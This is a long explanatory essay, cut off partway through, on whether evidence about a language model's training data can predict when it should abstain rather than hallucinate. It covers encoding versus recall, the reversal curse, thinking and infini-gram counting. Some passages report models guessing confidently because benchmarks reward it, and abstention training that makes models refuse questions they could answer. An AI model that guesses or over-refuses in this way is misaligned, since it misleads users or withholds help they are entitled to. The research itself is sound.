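# Using training data exposure evidence to predict where language models should abstain

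## The question and the background it needs

A language model produces text by predicting which word is likely to come next. When someone asks a model for the birthday of a little-known person, it can give the right date, give a wrong date, or decline to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

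Declining would have served the user better, and developers can train a model to decline. That training needs example questions labelled "you do not know this", and somebody has to decide which questions get the label. One option is to check the model's training data. If a birthday never appeared there, the model presumably cannot know it.

### How a model comes to guess

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, a training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) so that it better predicts each next word in an enormous body of text. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), nothing in this text marks statements as true or false, and the model sees only examples of fluent language. A model learns spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns, but it cannot work out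 a birthday that is missing from its training text, because birthdays follow no pattern. When the model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation is still fluent and looks confident, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved that facts without repeated support lead to errors even when the training text contains no falsehoods.

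The later stages of training, called post-training, turn this text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and the score for each answer guides the next adjustment to the model. Both can reduce false answers, but the tests developers use to choose between models reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

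OpenAI's published figures for two of its own models show how much accuracy alone can hide. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

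A *hallucination* is a false answer stated as if it were true. The word also covers other failures, such as summaries that contradict their source, but the birthday case concerns answering from memory, meaning from the model's weights alone, without searching the web or reading a supplied text. Search removes many of these errors, but a model that decides when to search must still identify which questions it can answer from memory.

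*Abstention* means declining to answer. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), sorts the reasons for it into three groups: the question has no clear answer, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would conflict with human values, for instance by endangering someone. Evidence about training data could help mainly to predict when the model lacks the knowledge. A model should abstain when a question has a false premise or asks for instructions to build a weapon, whatever its training data contained.

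Even the best current models fail to answer many factual questions correctly, so they still have many occasions to abstain. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that the company revised in October 2026 to drop questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. A model could score 0% by refusing every question, so the rate means little without the accuracy.

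### Why the labels must fit the model

Developers typically teach a model to abstain by fine-tuning it on questions, some paired with the correct answer and others with "I don't know". The right label depends on whether the model can answer the question. Its ability to name Warsaw as the capital of Poland, for example, depends on its training text, its size and the effects of later training. Labels that suit one model may therefore be wrong for another.

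Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, measured how much of an ordinary fine-tuning dataset goes beyond what one small model, Qwen3-4B, knows. They split the example answers in 3,468 conversations into single claims. For each claim that required knowledge, they had another model write five questions and sampled two answers to each question from Qwen. They counted a claim as known if at least two of its questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. By this test Qwen knew 79.4% of the claims, and training on the rest would have taught it to state things it could not reliably produce.

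Such examples in effect label unknown facts "answer", which is expected to teach the model to guess. When Becker and colleagues removed the unknown claims, and replaced an answer with a refusal where too little remained, the share of supported claims in the model's biographies of 500 people rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. But refusals rose from 4 to 252, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Nearly all of the new refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model had hallucinated, so much of the caution was justified. On a second test with a wider range of subjects, the retrained model also refused questions about some well-known subjects.

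Researchers disagree somewhat about how fine-tuning on unknown facts harms a model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on 8,000 facts that each model always answered correctly and 8,000 that it never did, then tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Qwen 2.5-1.5B's accuracy on those other facts reached 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new material. Training on known facts alone caused no such fall. The harm also depended on the kind of new fact. Facts about invented names that resembled real ones caused heavy forgetting, while even a million facts about random strings of characters caused almost none. A general habit of answering regardless of knowledge would not explain this difference, because any unknown fact should then do the same harm. Kaplan and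 colleagues conclude that the new facts mainly interfere with similar facts already stored.

The result weakens the simple guessing explanation but doesn't refute it, because the experiment counted errors only on questions the model had once answered correctly. A habit of guessing would show most on questions it could never answer. Under either explanation, "answer" is a bad label for an unknown fact.

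The opposite mistake is to label facts the model knows as "abstain", which teaches it to refuse needlessly. Wen and colleagues report several studies in which fine-tuning for abstention made models refuse too much. Tests that reward only refusal can miss this. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that do not exist, and Gemma 3 hallucinated in 73.3% of cases, compared with 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Part of this difference may come from reluctance to answer rather than better self-knowledge, because models that often abstained on invented concepts also tended to abstain relatively often on real ones.

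The usual way to fit labels to a model is to ask it each question and check the answer. This produces a *behavioural label*, which is "answer" where the model was right and "abstain" where it was wrong. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that lucky guesses can make an unknown fact look known, and formatting failures can make a known fact look unknown. They argue that training on these errors produces both excessive refusal and continued hallucination. An *exposure label* is based on evidence about the training data instead, so it would at least not depend on how one answer happened to come out.

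### From the training data to the decision to answer

The case for exposure labels rests on a chain of four steps:

1. The training data show whether the model saw the fact.
2. Whether the model saw the fact decides whether its weights store it.
3. Whether the weights store the fact decides whether the model can recall it in reply to a plain question.
4. Whether the model can recall the fact decides whether it should answer.

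Each step can fail, so each needs its own test against measured results. A search of the data may miss a birthday because the text words it in an unexpected way, or may find a page that contains the person's name and the right date but doesn't connect them. The model may have processed a single obituary among billions of documents and retained nothing from it. It may also fail to retrieve or apply knowledge it has stored. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) draws on earlier studies to argue that hallucination can reflect such failures as well as missing knowledge.

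Even the last step, from recall to answering, depends on how serious a mistake would be. Recall is often a matter of degree, since a model may give the right date in seven attempts out of ten. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring rule that makes the dependence exact. For a threshold τ between 0 and 1, a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ, and an abstention scores zero. If the model's chance of being correct is p, the expected score for answering is p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ, which simplifies to p − τ. Answering therefore beats abstaining only when p is greater than τ, and evidence about the training data cannot determine what τ should be. If τ is 0.85, a wrong answer loses 0.85 and a correct one earns 0.15, so a model that is right seven times in ten should abstain, but the same model should answer if τ is 0.5.

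The rule can be hard to satisfy. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to judge Qwen3-14B's answers and withhold the doubtful ones. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it let through more answers and fewer errors than a simpler confidence filter. On NQ-Open, a question set they had not trained it on, it still scored worse than refusing every question.

The chain also conflates whether a text was in the training data with whether the model can now answer correctly. A model may fail to recall a birthday that appeared in its training data. It may also give the correct birthday when the data didn't include it, either by luck or by inferring it from something else.

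Three kinds of evidence could start the chain. The simplest is a count of how often a fact appears in the training data. Researchers usually approximate this by counting the passages that name both the fact's subject and its object, such as a person and a date. Developers can do this with their own data, and anyone can do it for a model whose training data is public.

*Membership inference* means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data, for example from the probability the model assigns to the text. An outsider can try this without seeing the data, although many methods need word probabilities that some providers withhold.

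An *influence function* estimates how a model's output would change if training had left out one example or given it less weight. The calculation requires both the model's weights and its training examples, so only developers and researchers who work with fully open models can do it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses related methods to trace abstaining behaviour to individual fine-tuning examples, which is a different task from finding the documents from which a model learned a fact such as a person's birthday.

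### How to judge the evidence

Suppose a model cannot answer 200 of a developer's 1,000 questions. The *base rate* of unknown facts is then 20%, close to the share of unknown claims that Becker and colleagues found in their fine-tuning data. Suppose also that a test based on the training data flags 160 of the 200 unknown facts and wrongly flags 160 of the 800 known ones.

*Precision* is the share of flags that are correct. Here it is 160 out of 320, or 50%. If the developer labeled every flagged question "abstain", half of those labels would be for facts the model knows. The other 680 questions would be labeled "answer", wrongly in 40 cases.

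The *AUC* (area under the curve) measures how well a score ranks cases. Here it is the chance that a random unknown fact (a positive case) scores above a random known fact (a negative case), with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The test in the example flags 80% of unknown facts and 20% of known ones. It flags only the unknown fact in 64% of random pairs (0.8 × 0.8), and it flags both or neither in another 32%. The latter are ties and count as half, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

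If the questions are much harder and the model cannot answer 750 of the 1,000, as is roughly true of o4-mini on SimpleQA, the same test flags 600 unknown facts and 50 known ones. Its AUC is still 0.80, but its precision rises from 50% to 92%. On an easy set with only 50 unknown facts, it would flag 40 of them along with 190 known ones, and precision would drop to 17%. A developer therefore cannot tell from the AUC alone how many of the resulting "abstain" labels would be wrong.

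## What it means for a model to have learned a fact

To calculate precision or AUC, a developer must first decide which facts the model does not know. "Knowing" could mean any of the conditions in the chain from training data to answer, so each condition needs its own definition.

A model has *seen* a fact if the fact appeared, in any wording, in its training data. It has *encoded* the fact if its weights store it, which researchers test by checking whether the model completes the fact in a context like the one in its training text. It can *recall* the fact if it gives the right answer to a plain question without that context. It may also *answer correctly* when none of these conditions is met.

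### How the conditions come apart

Small models fail to encode many of the facts in their training data. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on facts from Wikipedia, which developers commonly use as training text. Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion weights, could complete only 14% of the facts, even when given the start of the passage that stated each one.

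A model can also encode a fact but be unable to recall it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, produced this failure by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six details, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the same questions about the other half. Models trained on a single wording of each biography could reproduce the text but averaged only 9.7% accuracy on the questions (*Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.2, 2023). When each biography appeared in five wordings with the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose above 96.6%. Larger models and longer training on the single wording did not help.

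Allen-Zhu and Li traced the difference to the models' hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes each word. After training on varied wordings, the hidden states at a person's name already contained that person's details, so mentioning the name in a question was enough to retrieve them. After training on one wording, the details were spread over the other words of the biography, which a question does not repeat.

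Recall depends on more than how often a fact appears in the training data, which makes it harder to predict by counting. Rewording a text improves recall more than repeating it verbatim. When Allen-Zhu and Li reworded the biographies of only some people, the models also answered more questions correctly about the rest. The order of training also mattered. Mixing the questions into pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, gave 86.6% accuracy even with one wording per biography.

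A model can answer correctly without having seen the fact. Many employers in the invented biographies had their headquarters in New York, so a model that always answered "New York" would often name the right city of work, including for people it had never read about. Calderon and colleagues describe a better-informed guess. A model that has not stored where Oasis played its first show might recall that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, and guess the right venue.

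### The reversal curse

Recall also depends on whether a question presents a fact in the same order as the training data. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as one naming Uriah Hawthorne as the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. Thirty facts always appeared with the description first and another 30 always with the name first, each in 30 wordings. For description-first facts, the model named the right person from the description 96.7% of the time but gave the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For name-first facts, it gave the right description from the name 50% of the time but never gave the right name from the description. It did not even assign the right name a higher probability than a random one. The varied wordings did not help the model answer reversed questions, because they all kept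 the same order.

Real facts show a similar asymmetry. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of a list of celebrities. When Berglund and colleagues gave it those parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33%, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but did not name Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is weaker than the experiment, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private people. However, models from the Llama 1 family, which had no such training, also did much better at naming the parent than the child.

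Swapping the two names in a sentence does not always produce a fair test of reversal. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines reversal through the inverse relation, so a model trained on "A has relation R to B" should produce A when asked what has the inverse relation to B. The question must also have only one answer. *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, but many other films could have too, so Calderon and colleagues added the director's name when they asked for the film.

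Different training data can weaken the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the fine-tuning data of a model with a billion weights and raised its success on reversed questions from near zero to 50%. Without such changes, one fact can need two labels, one for each direction of the question. A search for passages that name both Tom Cruise and Mary Lee Pfeiffer returns only one count, although GPT-4 could answer the question in only one direction.

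### Encoding and recall in 13 models

Calderon and colleagues measured encoding and recall separately on real facts. Their test set, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts that a language model extracted from Wikipedia and turned into questions. They used web search to discard questions with more than one answer, and manually checked the facts that were hardest for the strongest models.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. To test encoding, the researchers gave each model the Wikipedia passage about the band, cut off just before Paterson's name, and let it continue. Because a model trained as an assistant may not continue a text in the expected way, they also tried the same passage with a direct question in place of the unfinished sentence. To test recall, they asked four questions without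 the passage, two about the bassist's name and two about the band's, using a formal and a conversational wording for each.

Each model answered every question eight times. Its grade on a question was *c*/(*c* + *i*), where *c* is the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones. Vague or partly right answers counted as neither. A model *encoded* a fact if its grade exceeded 0.5 on either of the two passage tests. It *knew* the fact only if its grade exceeded 0.5 on all four plain questions. The researchers ran the plain questions both with and without *thinking*, in which the model writes intermediate text before it answers. They always tested encoding without thinking, so that a model could not reason its way to a fact it had not stored.

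They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI and sorted every fact into one of five groups. These are the results for four of the models, as percentages of the facts:

| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
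| Not encoded, known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Not encoded, not known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, both frontier models when the study appeared, encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without thinking, they encoded but failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the larger model encoded far more facts than the smaller one but couldn't recall many of the additional facts when asked directly. The main effect of size was therefore to change the reason for failure from not encoding a fact to not recalling it.

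The scoring rule widens the gap between encoding and recall, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed both wordings of the direct question for 82.9% and both wordings of the reverse question for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. A user who asks a single question, in the same direction as the Wikipedia text, would therefore see fewer failures than the headline figure suggests. The passage also gives the model about 100 words of context, from which a strong model may sometimes infer the missing name. Gemma 3 1B's low score suggests that the passages do not simply reveal the answers.

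The researchers compared formally and conversationally worded questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. This is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's result, which concerned the variety of wordings in the training text, not the questions.

Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models, but the difference disappeared when the models could choose from four options. The reverse version was then easier for nine models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the association in both directions but fail to retrieve it in one. The multiple-choice result does not fully establish this, because a model that can only recall a bassist from a band's name could still answer correctly by recalling the bassist of each listed band and comparing it with the one in the question. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and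 Chaudhry (2026) found signs that even models that had learned to answer reversed questions stored a separate entry for each direction, rather than a single fact usable in both. They studied models with a different training objective, so their result does not establish whether GPT-5 does the same.

#### Rare and popular facts

The difference between encoding and recall was largest for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking. Multiplied together, these rates mean that it knew about 60% of all rare facts and 84% of all popular ones, and nearly all of the gap between rare and popular facts arose in recall.

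If this holds generally, a low count in the training data may still predict wrong answers in a strong model, because the model would have stored the rare fact but be unable to produce it on demand. For small models, the explanation is still that they fail to store rare facts, since Gemma 3 4B had a much larger gap in encoding between rare and popular facts.

Page views are only a rough measure of how rarely a fact appears in the training text, because they count readers, and a fact on a seldom visited page may appear on many other websites. The test also covers only Wikipedia, where even an obscure subject has an article. A private person's birthday may appear in one document or in none, and these results do not suggest that a model would encode 94.5% of such facts. The researchers did not check that each passage was in each model's training data, but considered it likely because developers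 value Wikipedia.

### Reaching facts that a plain question misses

If a model stores facts it does not produce, other ways of testing it should reveal some of them. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in the hidden states. They defined knowledge of a fact by how well the model ranks possible answers. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, and the score K was the share of pairs in which the correct answer rated higher.

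An external rating uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to words. An internal rating comes from a simple classifier that the researchers trained to predict from the model's hidden states whether an answer is correct. They say a model has *hidden knowledge* if the internal rating gives a higher K than every external one.

One example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The list contained two correct and four wrong answers, giving eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model's own probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of these pairs, so K was 3/8. The internal classifier ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so K was 1.

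Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the internal score averaged 40% higher than the best external score. The difference ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. For 9% of the questions, the classifier rated the true answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The true answer was on the list only because the researchers had added it, so the experiment shows that the model can recognise an answer, not that a user could obtain it. When the classifier picked from the model's own 1,000 attempts, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% with the missing true answers added to the lists. The researchers tested only four types of fact, such as spouses and record labels, and no large models.

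Models can recognise some, but not all, of the facts they fail to recall. In *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026), models that could not recall a fact passed a recognition test in 37.8% of cases and failed it in the other 62.2%.

A hint can sometimes help a model retrieve a fact. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, started a model's reply with the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the right answer. In 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token, while a random first token lowered accuracy in every model. The hint gives away part of the answer, so a corrected error does not prove that the model had encoded the fact. But the models could also reach most of the corrected answers through their own reasoning over repeated attempts, which supports the view that they had stored them. Choosing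 the hint requires knowing the right answer, so the method can diagnose errors but not prevent them.

A model can recover some facts by thinking, without outside help. Models specially trained to think recovered 40–65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had found to be encoded but not directly known, and less than 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded. Thinking helped most where plain recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 percentage points on rare encoded facts and 11.3 on popular ones. The specially trained models also became more consistent from one attempt to the next, which would not happen if thinking merely produced a wider range of guesses. Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only told to reason step by step, became less consistent.

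*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons why thinking helps models answer questions that need no reasoning. The first is extra computation. On a set of short factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 20.6% without thinking and 26.2% when the researchers replaced its thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. More filler helped only up to a point, and over repeated attempts filler never matched real thinking.

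The other cause is that related facts help the model recall the missing one. With thinking turned off, the same model gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off again and gave the model the facts it had recalled, with the answer removed, and it still named Birendra. When they gave it filler text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

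This route is risky because the model may invent the related facts. On the short factual questions, 41.4% of the answers were correct when every fact in the thinking was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On a second set of questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions account for part of the difference because they make errors more likely in both the thinking and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

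### Checking the training data itself

None of these studies of existing models looked up whether the model had seen the fact. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, did so with OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers have published all of the training data. They sorted answers into a four-way table:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Robust memorisation | Knowledge attrition |
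| Not seen in training | Systematic generalisation | Epistemic void |

The table does not fully support the labels. A correct answer about something the model has seen may still be a guess, and "attrition" implies that the model lost a fact it may never have encoded. To show that exposure caused a correct answer, researchers would have to remove the text from the training data and retrain the model.

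Ye and colleagues made the seen questions by taking passages from the training data and having another model write a four-option question about each. They based the unseen questions on events after March 2025, the models' cutoff. The smallest model, with 7 billion weights, answered 70–76% of the seen questions correctly and 33–34% of the unseen ones. The largest, with 32 billion, answered 80–83% of the seen questions correctly and 44% of the unseen ones.

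Accuracy was higher on questions about *head* entities, whose names are among the most frequent in the training data, than on questions about *tail* entities, whose names appear exactly once. The smallest model scored 86.5% on head entities and 53.6% on tail entities, while the largest scored 92.2% and 68.2%.

A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so these scores overstate what the models know. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest blindly, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Solving for *k* gives about 38% for the smallest model on tail entities and 58% for the largest. These figures may still be too high, because a model can often rule out an implausible option. The format also tests recognition, which is easier than recall. Still, a model can know a fact that appeared only once in its training data, so a developer who labelled all such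 facts "abstain" would mislabel many that the model can at least recognise.

Ye and colleagues' study gives limited evidence about exposure because it counted mentions of entities' names rather than statements of facts. A head entity may appear in thousands of documents, only one of which states the fact in question. For a tail entity, the count is closer to the number of documents that state the fact, but an exact text search still misses other spellings and descriptions that don't use the name.

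The unseen questions pose a larger problem, because the low scores on them are partly a result of how they were selected. Ye and colleagues wanted to exclude anything the models could answer from older knowledge, so they first asked each model every question 11 times without answer options, and kept only the questions that all three models got wrong every time. Without this filter, accuracy on one set of current-events questions was 47.5% for the smallest model and 60.5% for the largest. On the other set, RealTime QA, it was 24.6% and 41.8%.

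The largest model scored 60.5% on events after its training data ended, not far below its 68.2% on entities named in only one training document. The comparison is loose because the two sets differ in difficulty, but it suggests that some of the model's success on these tail entities may come from general knowledge and ruling out wrong answers instead of from the one document that names them.

Ye and colleagues also report that the smallest model encodes rare facts well, at 84%, but expresses only 54%. The 54% is accuracy, while the 84% is the average score that a classifier of hidden states gave to the correct answers. A classifier that also rated wrong answers highly could reach the same average. Ye and colleagues therefore compare the rankings of the scores instead of their sizes, but the two figures are weak evidence of how much these models store and cannot recall.

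### Which facts call for abstention

A model should abstain when it cannot produce the right answer by the means it has available. Whether a given fact calls for abstention therefore depends on what the developer lets the model do:

| State of the fact | Neither thinking nor search | Thinking only | Thinking and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled directly | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Recalled only with thinking | Abstain | Think, then answer | Think or search |
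| Encoded but never recalled | Abstain | Abstain | Search |
| Not encoded | Abstain | Usually abstain | Search |

Out of 1,000 WikiProfile facts, GPT-5 would need to abstain on about 380 if it had to answer without thinking, and on about 160 if it could think first. Labels from a test without thinking would therefore teach it to abstain on more than 200 facts that it could have recalled. With search, it would need to abstain only when the search failed, and the labels would have to mark when to search instead.

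Exposure alone does not show whether a model has encoded a fact or knows it without thinking. If all 1,000 facts were in GPT-5's training data, as seems likely for facts from Wikipedia, exposure would support the label "answer" for all of them. A perfect test of encoding would still support that label for about 950, including about 340 that the model does not know without thinking. For many of those, the model fails only when the question is asked in one direction, so the label should apply to the question rather than the fact.

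The developer also cannot simply let the model judge when to abstain. When Ye and colleagues asked the largest OLMo 2 model whether its answers were correct, it judged 80–84% of them correctly on seen material and 64–67% on the unfiltered questions about later events.

Training data may be more useful for deciding what the model should do before it abstains. Thinking recovered about half of the encoded facts that a plain question had missed, but few of the missed facts that were not encoded. If the data contain many varied statements of a fact, there is good reason to let a model that fails to recall it at once think longer. If a thorough search of the data does not find the fact, more thinking is unlikely to help, and the model should look the answer up or, if it cannot, abstain.

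## Counting how often a fact appears in training data

Before searching the training data for a fact, a developer has to decide what counts as an appearance. A web page may state the fact, imply it or contradict it. Other sites may copy the page, and the model may be trained on the same copy several times. Developers also split long documents into *chunks*, which the model processes separately. If a person's name falls in one chunk and their birthday in the next, the document contains the fact but the model never processes the two together.

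Sources can also disagree. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) found one website that gives Mother Teresa's birthday as 26 August 1910 and another that gives 27 August. A count of pages about her birth would mix support for both dates. No single number therefore measures how often a model saw a fact, so researchers rely on *proxies*, which are things they can count in place of the fact.

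### One fact, five ways to count

One example of a fact to count is that the American football player Josh Allen plays for the Buffalo Bills. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) uses his Wikipedia article to show why mentions are hard to find. Its editors introduce him as Joshua Patrick Allen, a quarterback for the Buffalo Bills, then call the club "the Bills", "Buffalo" and "the team". In the passage about his work for a children's hospital, "Buffalo" means the city.

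| What the search counts | What it misses | What it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase "Josh Allen plays for the Buffalo Bills" | Every other wording, including the article's | Questions and denials that contain the phrase |
| The name "Josh Allen" | "Allen", "he", "the quarterback" | Pages that never mention his club, and pages about other people called Josh Allen |
| "Josh Allen" and "Buffalo Bills" in one passage | Passages with "the Bills" or "the team" instead | An old forecast that names both but expects him to join another club |
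| Any mention of the man and any mention of the club in one passage | Mentions that the linking software fails to resolve | Passages that mention both without the relation, such as a report of Allen playing against the Bills |
| Documents that a language model judges to state the fact | Documents that the model misreads or never receives | Documents that the model misreads |

Every method that searches for strings of letters can miss facts stated in other languages. A Japanese page about Allen may write both names in another script, so an English search would miss it, although a model trained on both languages might learn the fact from it.

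Missed mentions make a fact look rarer than it is, so a developer may give it the exposure label "abstain" when the model can answer correctly. False matches inflate the count and push the label towards "answer".

The co-occurrence count, in the third row, is the usual compromise. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses it because earlier work found that it approximates the number of full statements quite accurately. It also takes far less compute than having a model read each document, as Pan and colleagues did to decide whether two documents agreed about a fact, disagreed or concerned different facts. They paired only documents that shared a topic label or a name, to keep the number of comparisons manageable.

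### Searching trillions of tokens for a phrase

Reading a whole training set for each query would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, avoid this with a *suffix array*, a sorted list of every position in the text. A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end. Their toy example is the text *aabaca*, with positions numbered from 0 to 5:

1. Write down the suffix that starts at each position. Position 2, for example, gives *baca*.
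2. Sort the suffixes alphabetically, which gives *a*, *aabaca*, *abaca*, *aca*, *baca*, *ca*. Their starting positions, 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4, form the suffix array.
3. To count a search term, find the first and last suffixes that begin with it. Alphabetical order puts all such suffixes next to each other. Four of them begin with *a*, so the letter appears four times. Only *abaca* begins with *ab*, so that pair appears once.

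The program finds both ends by binary search. It compares the search term with the middle entry of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the term, and repeats. Doubling the length of the text adds only one comparison, so a list of 1.4 trillion positions needs about 40. Since each entry is a position in the text, the program can also retrieve the documents that contain the term.

The real system, infini-gram, sorts tokens instead of letters. Each token takes two bytes and each position five, so the index needs seven bytes per token, or 3.5 times the space of the text alone. For RedPajama, an open collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, Liu and colleagues built the index in about two days on one machine with 128 processors. Counting a phrase then took less than 20 milliseconds on average, and phrases of 1,000 tokens took hardly longer than phrases of two. The index stays on disk, so queries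 need little memory and no graphics processor.

Liu (2025), in *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, describes infini-gram mini, a smaller version of infini-gram. It compresses the text, keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and recalculates the others when needed for a query. The index is 0.44 times the size of the original text, but queries are slower. Counting a short string takes up to 0.4 seconds, and counting one of 1,000 characters took 25 seconds on one large collection. Liu and his co-workers indexed 83 terabytes of text this way, which took the equivalent of 99 days on one machine.

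Most of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers select their training data. A count there can suggest how common a fact is online, but not how often it appears in a particular model's training data. Developers typically filter out pages that a classifier rates as low-quality, and Pan and colleagues deliberately searched such discarded pages for rare facts.

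#### The public indexes

Anyone can query infini-gram's indexes online, and many are also available to download. These are the main ones in infini-gram's *API Endpoint* and infini-gram's *Python Package*:

| Text | Documents | Tokens | Index size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B Instruct, all training stages | 3.16 billion | 4.61 trillion | 35 TiB |
| Dolma 1.7 | 3.40 billion | 2.60 trillion | 20 TiB |
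| RedPajama | 931 million | 1.39 trillion | 8.9 TiB |
| The Pile (training part) | 211 million | 383 billion | 2.5 TiB |
| C4 (training part) | 365 million | 198 billion | 1.3 TiB |

The size for OLMo 2 is the sum of three separate downloads. Transferring them would cost about $3,500 at the listed fee of about $0.09 per gigabyte.

Infini-gram can also count co-occurrences, but the count depends on the settings. By default, two terms must appear within 100 tokens of each other. In a small part of the Pile, "natural language processing" and "deep learning" co-occur six times within 100 tokens and 14 times within 1,000 tokens.

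For terms with more than 50,000 matches, the program examines a random sample and estimates the total. In one small text, the default estimate for "this" and "that" is 982,128, about twice the exact count of 480,107. Sampling can also produce a count of zero for two common words, such as "birds" and "oil". A developer who relied on that zero would label a widely known fact "abstain".

An exact match may also be irrelevant to the question. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), about himself, it wrongly described him as a co-founder of the AI company Cohere. Ai2's tool for tracing answers, which uses infini-gram, highlighted training documents that shared phrases with the answer but were not about him.

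### Linking names to people and things

Gottesman and colleagues handled differences in wording by linking mentions to *entities*, which are particular people, places or things, each with its own number in the public database Wikidata. They annotated English Wikipedia (3.6 billion tokens) and trained 12 small models on it.

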